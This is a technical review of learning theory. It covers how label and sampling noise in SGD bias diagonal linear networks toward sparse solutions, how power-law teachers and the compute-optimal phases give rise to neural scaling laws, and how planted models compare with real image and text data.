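Suppose the courier's clerk has recorded only one parcel, which travelled one unit farther than average and was two units heavier, so $x = (1, 2)$. Its price was 3. To keep the example to two parameters, let $\theta_1 = u_1^2$ and $\theta_2 = u_2^2$. Any non-negative $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ with $\theta_1 + 2\theta_2 = 3$ fit the price.

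Suppose the true tariff charges only for distance, $\theta^* = (3, 0)$, and the student starts at $u = (1, 1)$. Its weights are then $(1, 1)$, which already fit the recorded price, so neither gradient descent nor ordinary SGD moves them. The generalisation error stays at $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$.

Now add a fresh error $s$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to the price at every step. With a factor of one quarter in the squared loss, as in most papers on this model, the step is

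$$u_i \to u_i\left[1 - \eta\, x_i\,(e - s)\right], \qquad e = \theta_1 + 2\theta_2 - 3.$$

Both the drift and the noise are proportional to $u_i$, so a parameter that reaches zero stays there.

The noise also pushes parameters towards zero, because a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original value. If $e = 0$ and the learning rate is small, the logarithm of $u_i$ falls on average by $\eta^2 x_i^2\sigma^2/2$ per step. In a typical run $u_i$ shrinks towards zero, but its mean over many runs does not fall, because a few runs reach very large values. *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses a random walk of this kind to explain its result.

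The two weights cannot both vanish, because the prediction would then fall below the recorded price and the drift would raise them again. Let $A$ be the sum of $-\eta(e - s)$ over the first $k$ steps, which is the same for both weights. As long as the student stays close to fitting the price,

$$\log\theta_1 \approx 2A - \eta^2\sigma^2 k, \qquad \log\theta_2 \approx 4A - 4\eta^2\sigma^2 k.$$

Eliminating $A$ gives

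$$\theta_2 \approx \theta_1^2\, e^{-2\eta^2\sigma^2 k}.$$

The weight on heaviness therefore shrinks towards zero, and the weight on distance grows to compensate. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the student is near $(2.0, 0.5)$ after 40,000 steps and near $(3, 0)$ after 200,000. The distance weight still fluctuates by about 0.09, which leaves a generalisation error of about 0.01 instead of 5. A decaying learning rate would remove most of this remaining error.

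Noise of equal strength in both parameters has no such effect. The students that fit the price form an ellipse, $u_1^2 + 2u_2^2 = 3$. The drift holds the student near this ellipse, but the noise does not depend on $u_i$, so it keeps pushing the student along the curve, and the student never settles at a sparse solution.

### The penalty behind the noise

The average change in $\log\theta_i$ per step is $-\eta x_i(2e + \eta\sigma^2 x_i)$. This is $-\eta$ times the slope of

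$$e^2 + \eta\sigma^2\left(x_1^2\theta_1 + x_2^2\theta_2\right)$$

with respect to $\theta_i$. Fresh noise therefore acts like a penalty on the sum of the weights, each multiplied by its squared input. Minimising squared error plus a penalty on the sum of absolute weights is a standard method for finding sparse solutions, called the Lasso. Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, derived the weighted form for any number of examples and weights.

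The penalty is a special case of a more general bias. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues showed in 2020 that fresh label noise moves a network that already fits its data towards parameters where the prediction has a smaller squared gradient. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) proved that training with such noise converges to near-stationary points of a training loss with a related penalty on sharp curvature. In the parcel example, the gradient of the prediction with respect to $u_i$ is $2x_iu_i$, so its squared length is $4(x_1^2\theta_1 + x_2^2\theta_2)$, the same weighted sum. For an ordinary linear student, the gradient is $x$ whatever the weights are, so fresh noise cannot make it smaller and only adds to the error.

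### Recovering a sparse teacher in many dimensions

HaoChen and colleagues studied $\theta_i = u_i^2$ with Gaussian inputs, exact recorded labels and a teacher with $r$ weights equal to 1 and the rest zero. All parameters start at the same value $\alpha$, which may be large. At each step, SGD draws one example and adds or subtracts a fixed amount $s_0$ from its label at random. They prove that with probability at least 0.9, every parameter ends within a chosen distance of the teacher's, provided that the number of examples is at least of order $r^2$, up to logarithms. (The Lasso needs only order $r$.)

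The proof has three stages. At first the learning rate is high, and noise shrinks every parameter below $1/d$. After the rate drops, the drift is stronger than the shrinkage only for the weights that the teacher uses, so those weights grow while the others keep shrinking. A final reduction in the learning rate removes most of the remaining fluctuations.

The theorem requires the noise level $s_0$ to be at least of order $\alpha^2d^2$, up to logarithms. With $d = 100$ and $\alpha = 1$ this is about 10,000, while the labels of a teacher with five non-zero weights have a standard deviation of 2.2. Much less noise was enough in simulations. HaoChen and colleagues trained a student with 100 weights on 40 examples from a teacher with five non-zero weights, again with $\alpha = 1$. With $s_0 = 1$, the student generalised much better than under gradient descent without noise.

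Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions did worse, even with its strength tuned and four times as many training steps. The comparison was not quite even, because only the label-noise runs used a decaying learning rate. But a second theorem supports the conclusion. If all the teacher's weights are zero and $n \le d/3$, then with probability at least 0.9 over the data, gradient descent with equal noise in all directions has no stationary distribution in the limit of small steps, however strong the noise is. The all-zero student lies in the flattest part of the loss, but the students that fit the data with large weights take up an infinite volume.

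Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues need far less noise for their theorem, which concerns the continuous-time version of training. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, there are enough examples, and SGD adds label noise to one example per step. Then the student keeps the right weights and the others go to zero if $\eta\sigma^2$ is below roughly twice the teacher's smallest non-zero weight, but every weight goes to zero if it is above roughly twice the largest. In a simulation with $n = 40$, $d = 100$ and four non-zero teacher weights, gradient descent and SGD both recovered the teacher to within about 0.002 with fresh label noise, and neither did without it.

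### Sampling noise as a smaller start

Sampling noise has a similar but weaker effect. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) analyses it with exact labels and no added noise, for $\theta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$. One SGD step multiplies $u_i$ by $1 - g_i$ and $v_i$ by $1 + g_i$, where $g_i = \eta x_i\ell$ and $\ell$ is the student's error on the current example, so it multiplies the product $u_iv_i$ by $1 - g_i^2$. Under gradient flow the steps are infinitely small and the product stays at $\alpha^2$, but under SGD it shrinks.

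Pesme and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient flow ends, with high probability, at a solution that fits all labels and minimises the same penalty as gradient flow from a smaller start,

$$\alpha_{\infty,i} = \alpha\,\exp\left(-\frac{\eta h_i}{2}\int_0^\infty L(s)\,ds\right).$$

Here $L$ is the mean squared training error, $s = \eta k$ is time after $k$ steps, and $h_i$ is the average square of the $i$-th input over the training data. (The paper's loss has a factor of one quarter, so its formula has 2 in place of $1/2$.) The longer the training error stays high, the smaller the effective start and the sparser the solution.

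They tested this with 40 examples, 100 weights and five non-zero teacher weights. SGD reached a lower generalisation error than gradient descent from the same start. They then calculated $\alpha_\infty$ from an SGD run that started at $\alpha = 0.01$. When they ran gradient descent from $\alpha_\infty$, it ended at nearly the same solution as SGD.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the learning rate. The theorem's explicit upper limit on $\eta$ has a factor of 400 in its denominator. At rates this low, the start shrinks by less than 0.1 per cent, if we estimate the integral from the training error of gradient flow. The large benefits appear in the simulations, which used the highest learning rate at which training still converged.

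Fresh label noise replaces $L$ with $L + \sigma^2$ in the integral. Sampling noise stops shrinking the effective start once the student fits all the labels, but fresh noise keeps shrinking it for as long as the trainer adds it. This is why HaoChen and colleagues could begin with large parameters. Pesme and colleagues also recommend adding label noise, but warn that too much slows training or prevents convergence.

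### The high-dimensional limit

These results describe which solution training reaches, but not the error along the way. García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, derived that error curve for one-pass SGD with exact labels. Their inputs have the scaling used in the rest of this report, with variance $1/d$ when all directions vary equally. With $t = k/d$ and $E$ for the generalisation error, their equations in this case are

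$$du_i = -\eta\,u_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)\,dt + \eta\sqrt{E}\;u_i\,dB_i,$$

$$dv_i = \eta\,v_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)\,dt - \eta\sqrt{E}\;v_i\,dB_i,$$

where the $B_i$ are independent Brownian motions. The teacher's weight $\theta_i^*$ enters the drift of its own coordinate directly. It affects the noise only through $E$, which averages over all coordinates and is the only link between them.

A few overlaps are not enough to predict $E$. The noise in each coordinate is proportional to the parameter itself, so the equation for one average contains further averages with higher powers of $u_i$ and $v_i$, and the chain never closes. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues therefore follow a matrix of averages that depends on four complex numbers $z_1, \dots, z_4$:

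$$S(t,z) = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d \frac{q_i q_i^\top}{(z_1-u_i)(z_2-v_i)(z_3-\theta_i^*)(z_4-\kappa_i)}, \qquad q_i = (\theta_i,\, \theta_i^*,\, 1).$$

Here $\kappa_i$ is $d$ times the variance of the $i$-th input. As a function of $z$, this matrix describes how the student's parameters, the teacher's weights and the input variances are jointly distributed over the coordinates. In the limit, it satisfies a deterministic equation, $\partial_t S = F(z, S)$, whose solution determines $E$.

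Over any fixed stretch of time, the error of a single SGD run differs from this prediction by at most order $d^{-\varepsilon}$, for any $\varepsilon$ below $1/2$. The theorem assumes that the inputs are Gaussian with independent entries and that the parameters stay bounded. For small learning rates and a teacher whose weights are all 1, the paper proves that the parameters stay bounded and that the error decays exponentially to zero.

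The equations confirm the shrinkage that Pesme and colleagues found. The noise makes the product of the two parameters fall as

$$u_iv_i = \alpha^2\exp\left(-\eta^2\int_0^t E\,dt'\right),$$

which is the earlier formula in different time units. It holds here for a dense teacher, so the shrinkage itself does not depend on sparsity. The paper does not show that it improves generalisation, since with unlimited data the student reaches the teacher anyway. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues leave the choice among several solutions to future work.

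They also present their equation as a correction to stochastic gradient flow at large learning rates. In simulations with $d = 100$ and five non-zero teacher weights, it tracked SGD more closely than the flow did as the learning rate $\eta$ increased. But at a constant learning rate the two equations become identical once time is rescaled by $\eta$, so the gap presumably comes from how the simulations matched or discretised time. The real advance is the new theorem, which holds at a fixed learning rate when $d$ is large, whereas earlier theory justified the flow only for very small learning rates.

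### A dense teacher in the same example

Fresh label noise helped in the parcel example only because the true tariff was sparse. Tariffs of $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1.5)$, the second of which charges only for weight, also give a price of 3 for the recorded parcel. The training data are therefore the same under all three tariffs, so the student ends in the same place, but its generalisation error is very different.

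| True tariff | Error without noise, at $(1, 1)$ | Error with fresh noise, near $(3, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(3, 0)$ | 5 | 0 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 0 | 5 |
| $(0, 1.5)$ | 1.25 | 11.25 |

The table leaves out the small fluctuations around $(3, 0)$. For the dense tariff $(1, 1)$, the starting point is already perfect, so the comparison favours training without noise. Gradient flow still does better from $u = (0.5, 0.5)$, where it ends at about $(0.55, 1.22)$ with an error of 0.25, while fresh noise again leads to $(3, 0)$ and an error of 5.

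The last row shows that a sparse teacher is not sufficient either. Fresh noise penalises each weight by its squared input, so with this one parcel it removes the weight that matters, which is on the larger input. Starting from very small weights without noise would lead to $(0, 1.5)$ instead, because that method minimises the plain sum of the weights. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues give a condition on the inputs that rules out such failures. With many Gaussian examples, the average squared inputs are nearly equal, so the two methods usually favour the same solution.

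With more weights, the student cannot recover a dense teacher for a similar reason. The sparse solutions that Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues describe have at most $n$ non-zero weights, so if the teacher uses all $d$, the student wrongly sets at least $d - n$ of them to zero. The harm is much smaller when data are plentiful. With unlimited data and equal input variances, the penalty lowers each positive weight by only $\eta\sigma^2/2$ and sets those smaller than that to zero. Nishiyama and Imaizumi find the same kind of threshold when weight decay on $u$ and $v$ replaces fresh noise.

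Whether a teacher is sparse also depends on the coordinates. Rotating Gaussian inputs with equal variances leaves linear regression started from zero unchanged, but it turns a teacher with one non-zero weight into one with many. A diagonal network trained on the rotated inputs would then be biased against the correct answer.

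## Power-law teachers and neural scaling laws

A teacher can also be intermediate between sparse and dense, with weights that are all non-zero but shrink steadily from one input direction to the next. If the weights and the input variances both shrink as powers of their rank, the student's error falls as a power of training time. The loss of large neural networks falls in a similar way.

For a language model with $N$ parameters trained on $n$ examples, the test loss often fits

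$$L(N,n) \approx L_\infty + c_N N^{-\alpha_N} + c_n n^{-\alpha_n},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Researchers call such a formula a neural scaling law. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, is roughly proportional to $N$ times the number of examples processed, so a fitted law shows how to divide a budget between a larger model and longer training. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, includes the question of which properties of the data, task or architecture produce the power laws. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the formula itself may be an artefact of overly constrained fits.

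### The loss under the drift alone

Let the input directions be independent, and let direction $j$ have variance $j^{-2a}$ (instead of the usual $1/d$) and teacher weight $\theta_j^* = j^{-b}$. In one-pass SGD from a zero start, the drift shrinks the student's error in direction $j$ by a fraction $\eta j^{-2a}$ per step. With $s = \eta k$ after $k$ steps, and without noise, the generalisation error is

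$$E(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} j^{-2a-2b}\, e^{-2 j^{-2a} s}.$$

Each direction decays exponentially, but at its own rate. The student has learned direction $j$ once $s$ is well above $j^{2a}$, so at time $s$ it has learned roughly the first $J = s^{1/(2a)}$ directions. The error that remains is the tail of the sum, $\sum_{j>J} j^{-2a-2b}$, which is proportional to $J^{-(2a+2b-1)}$. Therefore

$$E(s) \propto s^{-(2a+2b-1)/(2a)}.$$

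Replacing the sum by an integral also gives the constant. If $c$ is the exponent $(2a+2b-1)/(2a)$, then $E(s) \approx \Gamma(c)\,(2s)^{-c}/(2a)$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function.

The power law requires $a > 0$ and $2a + 2b > 1$. If $a = 0$, all directions decay at the same rate and the error falls exponentially, as in the equal-variance case. If $2a + 2b \le 1$, the weak directions together carry almost all the label variance, and the error stays near its initial value at any fixed time as $d$ grows. For finite $d$, the power law holds from about $s = 1$ to $s = d^{2a}$, when the student learns the weakest direction.

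For $a = 1$ and $b = 1/4$, the exponent is $0.75$ and $E(s) \approx 0.364\, s^{-0.75}$. The error starts at 1.34 and falls to about 0.012 at $s = 100$, when the student has learned roughly the first 10 directions. Halving the error takes 2.5 times as many steps at any point on the curve.

### Model size and sampling noise

*4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit on model size. The student has $N$ parameters and receives only $N$ fixed random mixtures of the inputs. Labels are exact and every example is new. The loss again follows a Volterra equation, and for $2a > 1$ and a fixed learning rate, its solution is of the same order as the sum of the following terms.

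| Part of the loss | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Teacher not yet learned | $k^{-(2a+2b-1)/(2a)}$ |
| Model limit | $N^{-(2a+2b-1)}$ if $2b<1$, $N^{-2a}$ if $2b>1$ |
| Distortion, if $2b>1$ | $N^{-1}\,k^{-(2a-1)/(2a)}$ |
| Sampling noise | $k^{-(4a-1)/(2a)}$ |

For $2b<1$, the model limit is the tail of the teacher beyond the first $N$ directions. For $2b>1$, the random mixtures cause a larger error. To give the strongest direction its correct weight, the student must combine mixtures that also put random weights of order $1/\sqrt N$ on the other directions. It can cancel these unwanted weights in about $N$ directions, and the rest contribute an error of $\frac1N\sum_{j>N}j^{-2a}$, which is of order $N^{-2a}$. Earlier in training, the student has cancelled them only in the $k^{1/(2a)}$ directions it has learned, and the same sum, taken over the remaining directions, gives the distortion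 term.

The exponent for sampling noise follows from the drift calculation. Noise perturbs each weight in proportion to the standard deviation of its input, $j^{-a}$. The student removes these perturbations as slowly as it would learn a teacher with $b = a$, so setting $b = a$ in the time exponent gives the noise exponent, $(4a-1)/(2a)$. The drift therefore learns the teacher faster than it removes the noise exactly when the teacher is easy enough that $b > a$.

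With a fixed batch size, compute is $C = Nk$, and the best model size balances the two terms that limit the loss. Paquette and colleagues call the resulting regions phases. For $2a>1$ they are as follows.

| Phase | Condition | What limits the loss | Best $N$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | $b<1/2$ | time, model size | $C^{1/(2a+1)}$ | $C^{-(2a+2b-1)/(2a+1)}$ |
| II | $1/2<b<a$ | time, distortion | $C^{b/(a+b)}$ | $C^{-(2a+2b-1)/(2a+2b)}$ |
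| III | $b>a$ | noise, distortion | $C^{1/2}$ | $C^{-(4a-1)/(4a)}$ |

In the example with $a = 1$ and $b = 1/4$, which is in Phase Ia, the best way to use a thousand times more compute is to train ten times as many parameters for a hundred times as many steps. This lowers the loss by a factor of about 32.

SGD noise changes the best model size only in Phases III and IV. In Phases I and II, gradient descent on the population risk would give the same exponents as SGD. In Phase III, noise makes a smaller model optimal. For $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, balancing the noiseless terms would give $N \propto C^{2/3}$ and a loss of $C^{-5/6}$, but with noise the best size is $C^{1/2}$ and the loss is $C^{-3/4}$. The noise takes time to become the larger term, so small simulations may still show the noiseless balance. Phase IV has $b > 1/2$ and $a$ between $1/4$ and $1/2$, where the learning rate must shrink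 as the number of directions grows. For $a$ above about 0.29, the best size is again $C^{1/2}$. Below that, the noise is so strong that it is better to use more of the compute budget on parameters.

These results come from an equation that replaces the random mixing matrix with a deterministic function. The paper supports this replacement numerically but does not prove it. In simulations on the boundary between Phases II and III, with 200 to 12,800 parameters, the fitted compute exponent was 0.648 and the predicted one 0.643. Elsewhere the agreement takes longer to appear, and some fitted exponents were still drifting with a day of computing on one A100 graphics processor. Paquette and colleagues present this as a warning about scaling laws fitted to real models.

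Label noise adds an error term that does not shrink with more training steps at a fixed learning rate. For a student without a size limit, *Momentum in large-batch training* (2026) gives the error as $(\eta k)^{-c} + \eta\sigma^2/B$, up to constants. The best fixed learning rate for a run of $k$ steps balances the two terms, and the final error then falls as $k^{-c/(c+1)}$. In the example, this lowers the exponent from 0.75 to 0.43, so label noise can change the exponent of a scaling law as well as its constants.

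The training algorithm can also change the scaling law. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) reports an earlier argument that, in the same model, a form of Nesterov momentum adapted to the dimension gives a better scaling law when $2a > 1$.

### Why time and size have different exponents

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) uses dynamical mean-field theory to study nearly the same student, mostly under gradient flow, and also allows a finite data set. (Its $a$ and $b$ correspond to $2a+2b$ and $2a$ here.) The paper attributes all the limits on the loss to the number of directions the student can use. The student can use about $N$ directions with $N$ parameters and about $n$ with $n$ examples, but only $k^{1/(2a)}$ after $k$ steps, because weak inputs produce small gradients. The exponents for model size and data are therefore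 both $2a+2b-1$, and the exponent for time is this value divided by $2a$. When $2a > 1$, training time should grow faster than model size.

For $2b > 1$, the two papers give different exponents for model size. Bordelon and colleagues keep $2a+2b-1$, up to a maximum of $4a$, whereas Paquette and colleagues find $2a$. The argument about unwanted weights supports $2a$. Bordelon and colleagues also omit the distortion term when they calculate the best model size, so the two papers' compute-optimal curves agree only in Phase Ia.

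Both groups find support in Chinchilla, a 2022 language-model study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in which the best model size and the best amount of data grew at nearly the same rate. Paquette and colleagues point to the large region where $N \propto C^{1/2}$, while Bordelon and colleagues point to the small remaining asymmetry, so Chinchilla does little to decide between the two papers.

A better test measures $a$ and $b$ before predicting the loss. Bordelon and colleagues did this for residual networks that classify images as animate or inanimate. They first linearised the networks, treating the output as a linear function of the parameters near their starting values, so that training amounts to linear regression on fixed features. The feature variances fell with exponent 2.0, and the share of the task left unexplained by the strongest features fell with exponent 0.15. In the notation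 used here, $a = 1$ and $b \approx -0.43$, so the teacher's weights grow along the weaker directions. The predicted loss, $C^{-0.05}$, closely matched that of the linearised networks. Ordinary networks, which change their features during training, improved with compute at a substantially better rate.

### Many abrupt steps, one smooth curve

A network that learns features can find the teacher's units one at a time. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer teacher whose units have orthogonal weight vectors and output weights $v^*_j \propto j^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1/2$. The inputs vary equally in all directions, so the power law is entirely in the teacher. The activation is even, with an information exponent above 2, so SGD needs a long search to find each unit.

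Suppose the activation function is the fourth Hermite polynomial. Early in the search, the overlap $m$ between a student unit and its teacher unit follows

$$\frac{d(m^2)}{ds} = 8\,v^*_j\,m^4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m^2(s) = \frac{1}{1/m_0^2 - 8 v^*_j s},$$

where $m_0$ is the overlap at the start. For $m_0^2 = 0.001$ and $v^*_j = 1$, the formula diverges at $s = 125$. Halfway there $m^2$ is still only 0.002, and after 99 per cent of the time it is 0.1. The error hardly changes during the search and then drops abruptly by an amount proportional to $(v^*_j)^2$.

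The time of the drop is proportional to $1/v^*_j$, or $j^\beta$. By time $s$ the student has therefore found about $s^{1/\beta}$ units, and the rest contribute

$$E(s) \propto \sum_{j > s^{1/\beta}} j^{-2\beta} \propto s^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}.$$

Many drops in the loss at different times add up to a smooth power law. A student with $m$ units can find about $m$ teacher units, which leaves an error of order $m^{-(2\beta-1)}$.

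This calculation treats the searches as independent, although all student units share one error and could be drawn to the same teacher unit. Ren and colleagues prove that this interference stays small if the student starts with very small weights. Once a student unit has copied a teacher unit, that part of the error disappears and no longer attracts the others. The proof assumes one-pass SGD on exact labels, a very small learning rate, and a number of teacher units that is at most a small power of $d$. The result holds up to logarithmic factors. In a simulation with 2,048 inputs, 1,024 teacher units and $\beta = 0.8$, gradient descent on the population risk gave a compute exponent slightly above the predicted $1/3$.

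Because of sampling noise, SGD needs a learning rate proportional to a weak unit's weight to find that unit, so the number of steps grows as $1/(v^*_j)^2$ instead of $1/v^*_j$. If the learning rate is tuned to the length of the run, the error after $n$ examples falls as $n^{-(2\beta-1)/(2\beta)}$. This exponent is half the one for the error as a function of $s$.

*Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) covers quadratic units, as in phase retrieval. This case is harder because every student unit responds to many teacher units from the start. The paper solves it with an exact matrix equation for the overlaps and obtains the same exponents for time and width. The overlap grows exponentially in this case, so the search for unit $j$ takes a time of order $(\log d)/v^*_j$ and the rise takes about $1/v^*_j$. The steps are therefore sharp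 only when $\log d$ is large, but it is about 7 at $d = 1{,}000$.

For $\beta < 1/2$, most of the teacher's output comes from its many weak units. The error, as a fraction of its initial value, then follows $1 - C_0\,t^{(1-2\beta)/\beta}$, where $C_0$ is a constant and $t$ is suitably rescaled time. This is not the usual kind of scaling law. The student must be about as wide as the teacher to reach a low error. At $\beta = 0$ all units have equal weight and the error falls in a single drop. The theorem for SGD applies to a version that keeps the student's weight vectors orthogonal during training and adds a final fitting stage, but Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that ordinary SGD has the same exponents.

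Two 2026 papers derive the exponent $(2\beta-1)/(2\beta)$ without analysing SGD. In one of them, *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) calculate the lowest error any method could achieve with noisy labels and a teacher about as wide as the input. The calculation is heuristic but agrees with simulations. Unit $j$ becomes recoverable when $n$ exceeds a multiple of $d/(v^*_j)^2$, so the lowest possible error falls as $n^{-(2\beta-1)/(2\beta)}$ until all units are recoverable, and as $1/n$ after that. The slow decay is therefore due to the task rather than a weakness of SGD, although SGD can need far more examples to begin with.

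Nguyen and Barbier also trained students with Adam, a common variant of SGD, on a teacher with 100 units. The error was lowest when the student had roughly as many units as the number of teacher units that could be learned from the data, and wider students overfitted.

The other paper, *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026), uses a teacher with several layers and an algorithm based on eigenvectors. A feature again becomes detectable when the number of examples exceeds a multiple of one over its squared weight, and the undetected features make up the error.

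### Where the exponents come from

All these models assume a power law in the teacher or the inputs, and the power law in the loss follows from it. Sequential learning alone does not produce one. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) points out that step-like learning of single features can add up to any decreasing curve. If the teacher's weights fell exponentially with rank, for example, the same argument would give an error proportional to $1/s^2$, up to logarithms, whatever the rate of the exponential.

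A single observed exponent does not identify the mechanism. Linear regression with $a = 1$ and $b = 1/4$ and the two-layer teacher with $\beta = 0.8$ both have a time exponent of 0.75. Their size exponents differ, at 1.5 and 0.6, so a pair of exponents is more informative than one. But Phase Ia has two free parameters, $a$ and $b$, and can fit any pair in which the size exponent is larger than the time exponent and the time exponent is below 1. Such a fit is no evidence for the model unless $a$ and $b$ are measured separately.

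The two-layer teacher has only one parameter, so its prediction can be tested. Suppose the loss falls with model size with an exponent of $1/3$, close to the values fitted to language models. Then $\beta = 2/3$, and the exponent should be 0.5 in training time at a fixed learning rate, or 0.25 in data at the best learning rate for each run. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) cites two estimates of the data exponent for the Chinchilla models, 0.28 from the original paper and 0.37 from a later refit. Both lie between the two predictions. The comparison is rough because language models have many layers and train on cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the correct next word, instead of squared error.

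A theory can explain the exponent observed on real data only if its inputs come from measurements of that data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for text. In TinyStories, a collection of short generated stories, the correlation between tokens (words or parts of words) $r$ places apart falls as $r^{-0.88}$. The gap between the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $r$, and its limit shrinks as $r^{-0.325}$. With $n$ training tokens, random error in the measured correlations is of order $n^{-1/2}$, so a model can detect correlations up to a distance of about $n^{1/(2\times0.88)}$. The gap between the loss and its limit should then shrink as $n^{-0.325/(2\times0.88)}$, or $n^{-0.185}$.

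The argument is the same as for teacher units, with a detection threshold and an undetected tail, but both exponents come from text. Transformers trained from scratch followed the prediction, and so did models trained on Wikipedia articles, where the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated the uncertainty exponent from the losses of trained models because counting long contexts directly is infeasible. Several architectures gave consistent values. The tests cover distances of only a few tens of tokens.

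Liu and Gore argue that the exponents come from the softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, rather than from the data. In their account, when the correct distribution is concentrated on a few tokens, the gradients shrink as a power of time whatever the data look like, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. They fitted four Pythia language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and found time exponents between 0.31 and 0.37. The planted models in this section cannot test this explanation because they use squared loss and have no softmax.

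The text experiments do not settle the matter either. The predicted exponents for the two collections differ by 0.044, with a combined uncertainty of about 0.028, which is weak evidence that the exponent changes with the data. Both are far below $1/3$, however. Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories may describe different stages of training. The exponent would depend on the data while the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and would be $1/3$ once the predictions are sharp. In that case, a different training text would change the slope of the loss curve early in training, but only its height later.

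## Replacing artificial inputs and labels with real ones

Besides a scaling exponent, a planted model predicts the plateau in the error curve, the order in which a student learns different parts of a task, and the level at which the error settles. To see which of these predictions hold on real data, researchers have replaced the artificial parts of the models one at a time. Most began with the inputs, because a teacher can label photographs as easily as random vectors.

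### Real images with planted labels

Goldt and colleagues made the simplest replacement in 2019, when they used MNIST images as inputs to check their result on surplus hidden units. They replaced the original labels with those of a sigmoidal teacher with four hidden units, with label noise of $\sigma = 0.1$. The final error depended on student size in nearly the same way as with Gaussian inputs.

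They explain this with the central limit theorem. A hidden unit responds to a weighted sum of 784 pixels, which is close to Gaussian if no small group of pixels dominates it and the weights are unrelated to the image. Then only the mean and covariance of the inputs matter.

The test is not very demanding, though. In linear regression, one-pass SGD settles at the same error floor for any inputs with the same total variance, because directions with more variance pick up more noise but the drift also corrects them faster. Final errors can therefore agree even if the students learned at very different speeds. The random teacher also makes agreement more likely, since it combines pixels in a way unrelated to what the images show.

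### The hidden manifold model

Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and real images fill only a small part of pixel space. MNIST images vary in an estimated 14 or so independent ways, and CIFAR10 images, which are small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each, vary in about 35. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020) built this property into a planted model, the hidden manifold model, in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*.

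Each input starts as a vector $c$ of $D$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, the latent coordinates. A fixed matrix $F$ mixes them, and a function $f$ then acts on each entry:

$$x_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\, f(u_i), \qquad u_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{r=1}^{D} c_r F_{ri}.$$

The teacher computes the label from $c$, but the student receives only $x$. This reflects the idea that a photograph's label depends on what the photograph shows and not on every pixel.

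The inputs are now correlated and far from Gaussian, but the model can still be solved. An odd $f$ can be split into a linear part $bu$, with $b = \langle u f(u)\rangle$, and a remainder. If $f$ is the sign function, $b^2$ is 0.64, so the remainder accounts for 36 per cent of the input variance. The latent coordinates determine the remainder completely, but it acts like independent Gaussian noise in the student's weighted sums when $D$ and $d$ are both large. The student's and teacher's sums are then jointly Gaussian, which Goldt and colleagues call the Gaussian equivalence property. The overlap equations for two-layer networks still apply, except that each overlap becomes a function of an eigenvalue, because the student learns strong input directions faster than weak ones.

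A short calculation with a linear teacher, a linear student and the sign function shows how the dimension of the manifold affects the error. The student can recover the teacher's sum from the linear parts of the pixels, but the nonlinear remainders add noise. The student averages this noise over $d$ pixels and has $D$ latent coordinates to recover. When $D$ is much smaller than $d$, the best student's error is about $0.57\,D/d$ of the label variance. At the MNIST ratio of 14 to 784, this is about 1 per cent.

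Goldt and colleagues found the same trend for sigmoidal networks with two hidden units in both teacher and student. The final error rose with $D/d$ in theory and in experiments with $D$ between 25 and 200. Theory and experiment disagreed when both $D$ and $D/d$ were small, because random features give the teacher's units a slight effective overlap even if their weight vectors are orthogonal. Including an overlap of $1/D$ in the theory brought its predictions much closer to the experiments. The simplified solution behind these predictions works up to a $D/d$ of about 0.2.

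The learning rate had hardly any effect on the final error, whereas in the usual planted model with noisy labels the final error is roughly proportional to the learning rate. Linear regression suggests that this is because the part of the label that the student cannot express acts like label noise and remains however small the steps are. SGD increases this unavoidable error by a fraction $\eta/(2-\eta)$, which is only 11 per cent at $\eta = 0.2$.

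### Comparing the model with real labels

The same paper compares the hidden manifold model with networks trained on real images and their real labels. On data from a ten-unit teacher, students with one, two, four and eight hidden units all first fell to about the error of the one-unit student. After this plateau, the larger students' errors fell further, and the largest student did best. Students trained to separate odd from even MNIST digits went through the same sequence, as did students trained on CIFAR10 and on images of clothing. The theory did not predict the error curves for the real data, so the model and the real data agree only in the order of these stages.

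A second comparison concerns individual examples. Arpit and colleagues had trained 100 networks on CIFAR10 for a single epoch, from different starting weights, and found that the networks almost always classified some images correctly and others incorrectly. Goldt and colleagues repeated this with planted data. They found similarly easy and hard examples among inputs from the hidden manifold, but not among Gaussian inputs. Shuffling the labels removed this difference between examples in every data set, including CIFAR10.

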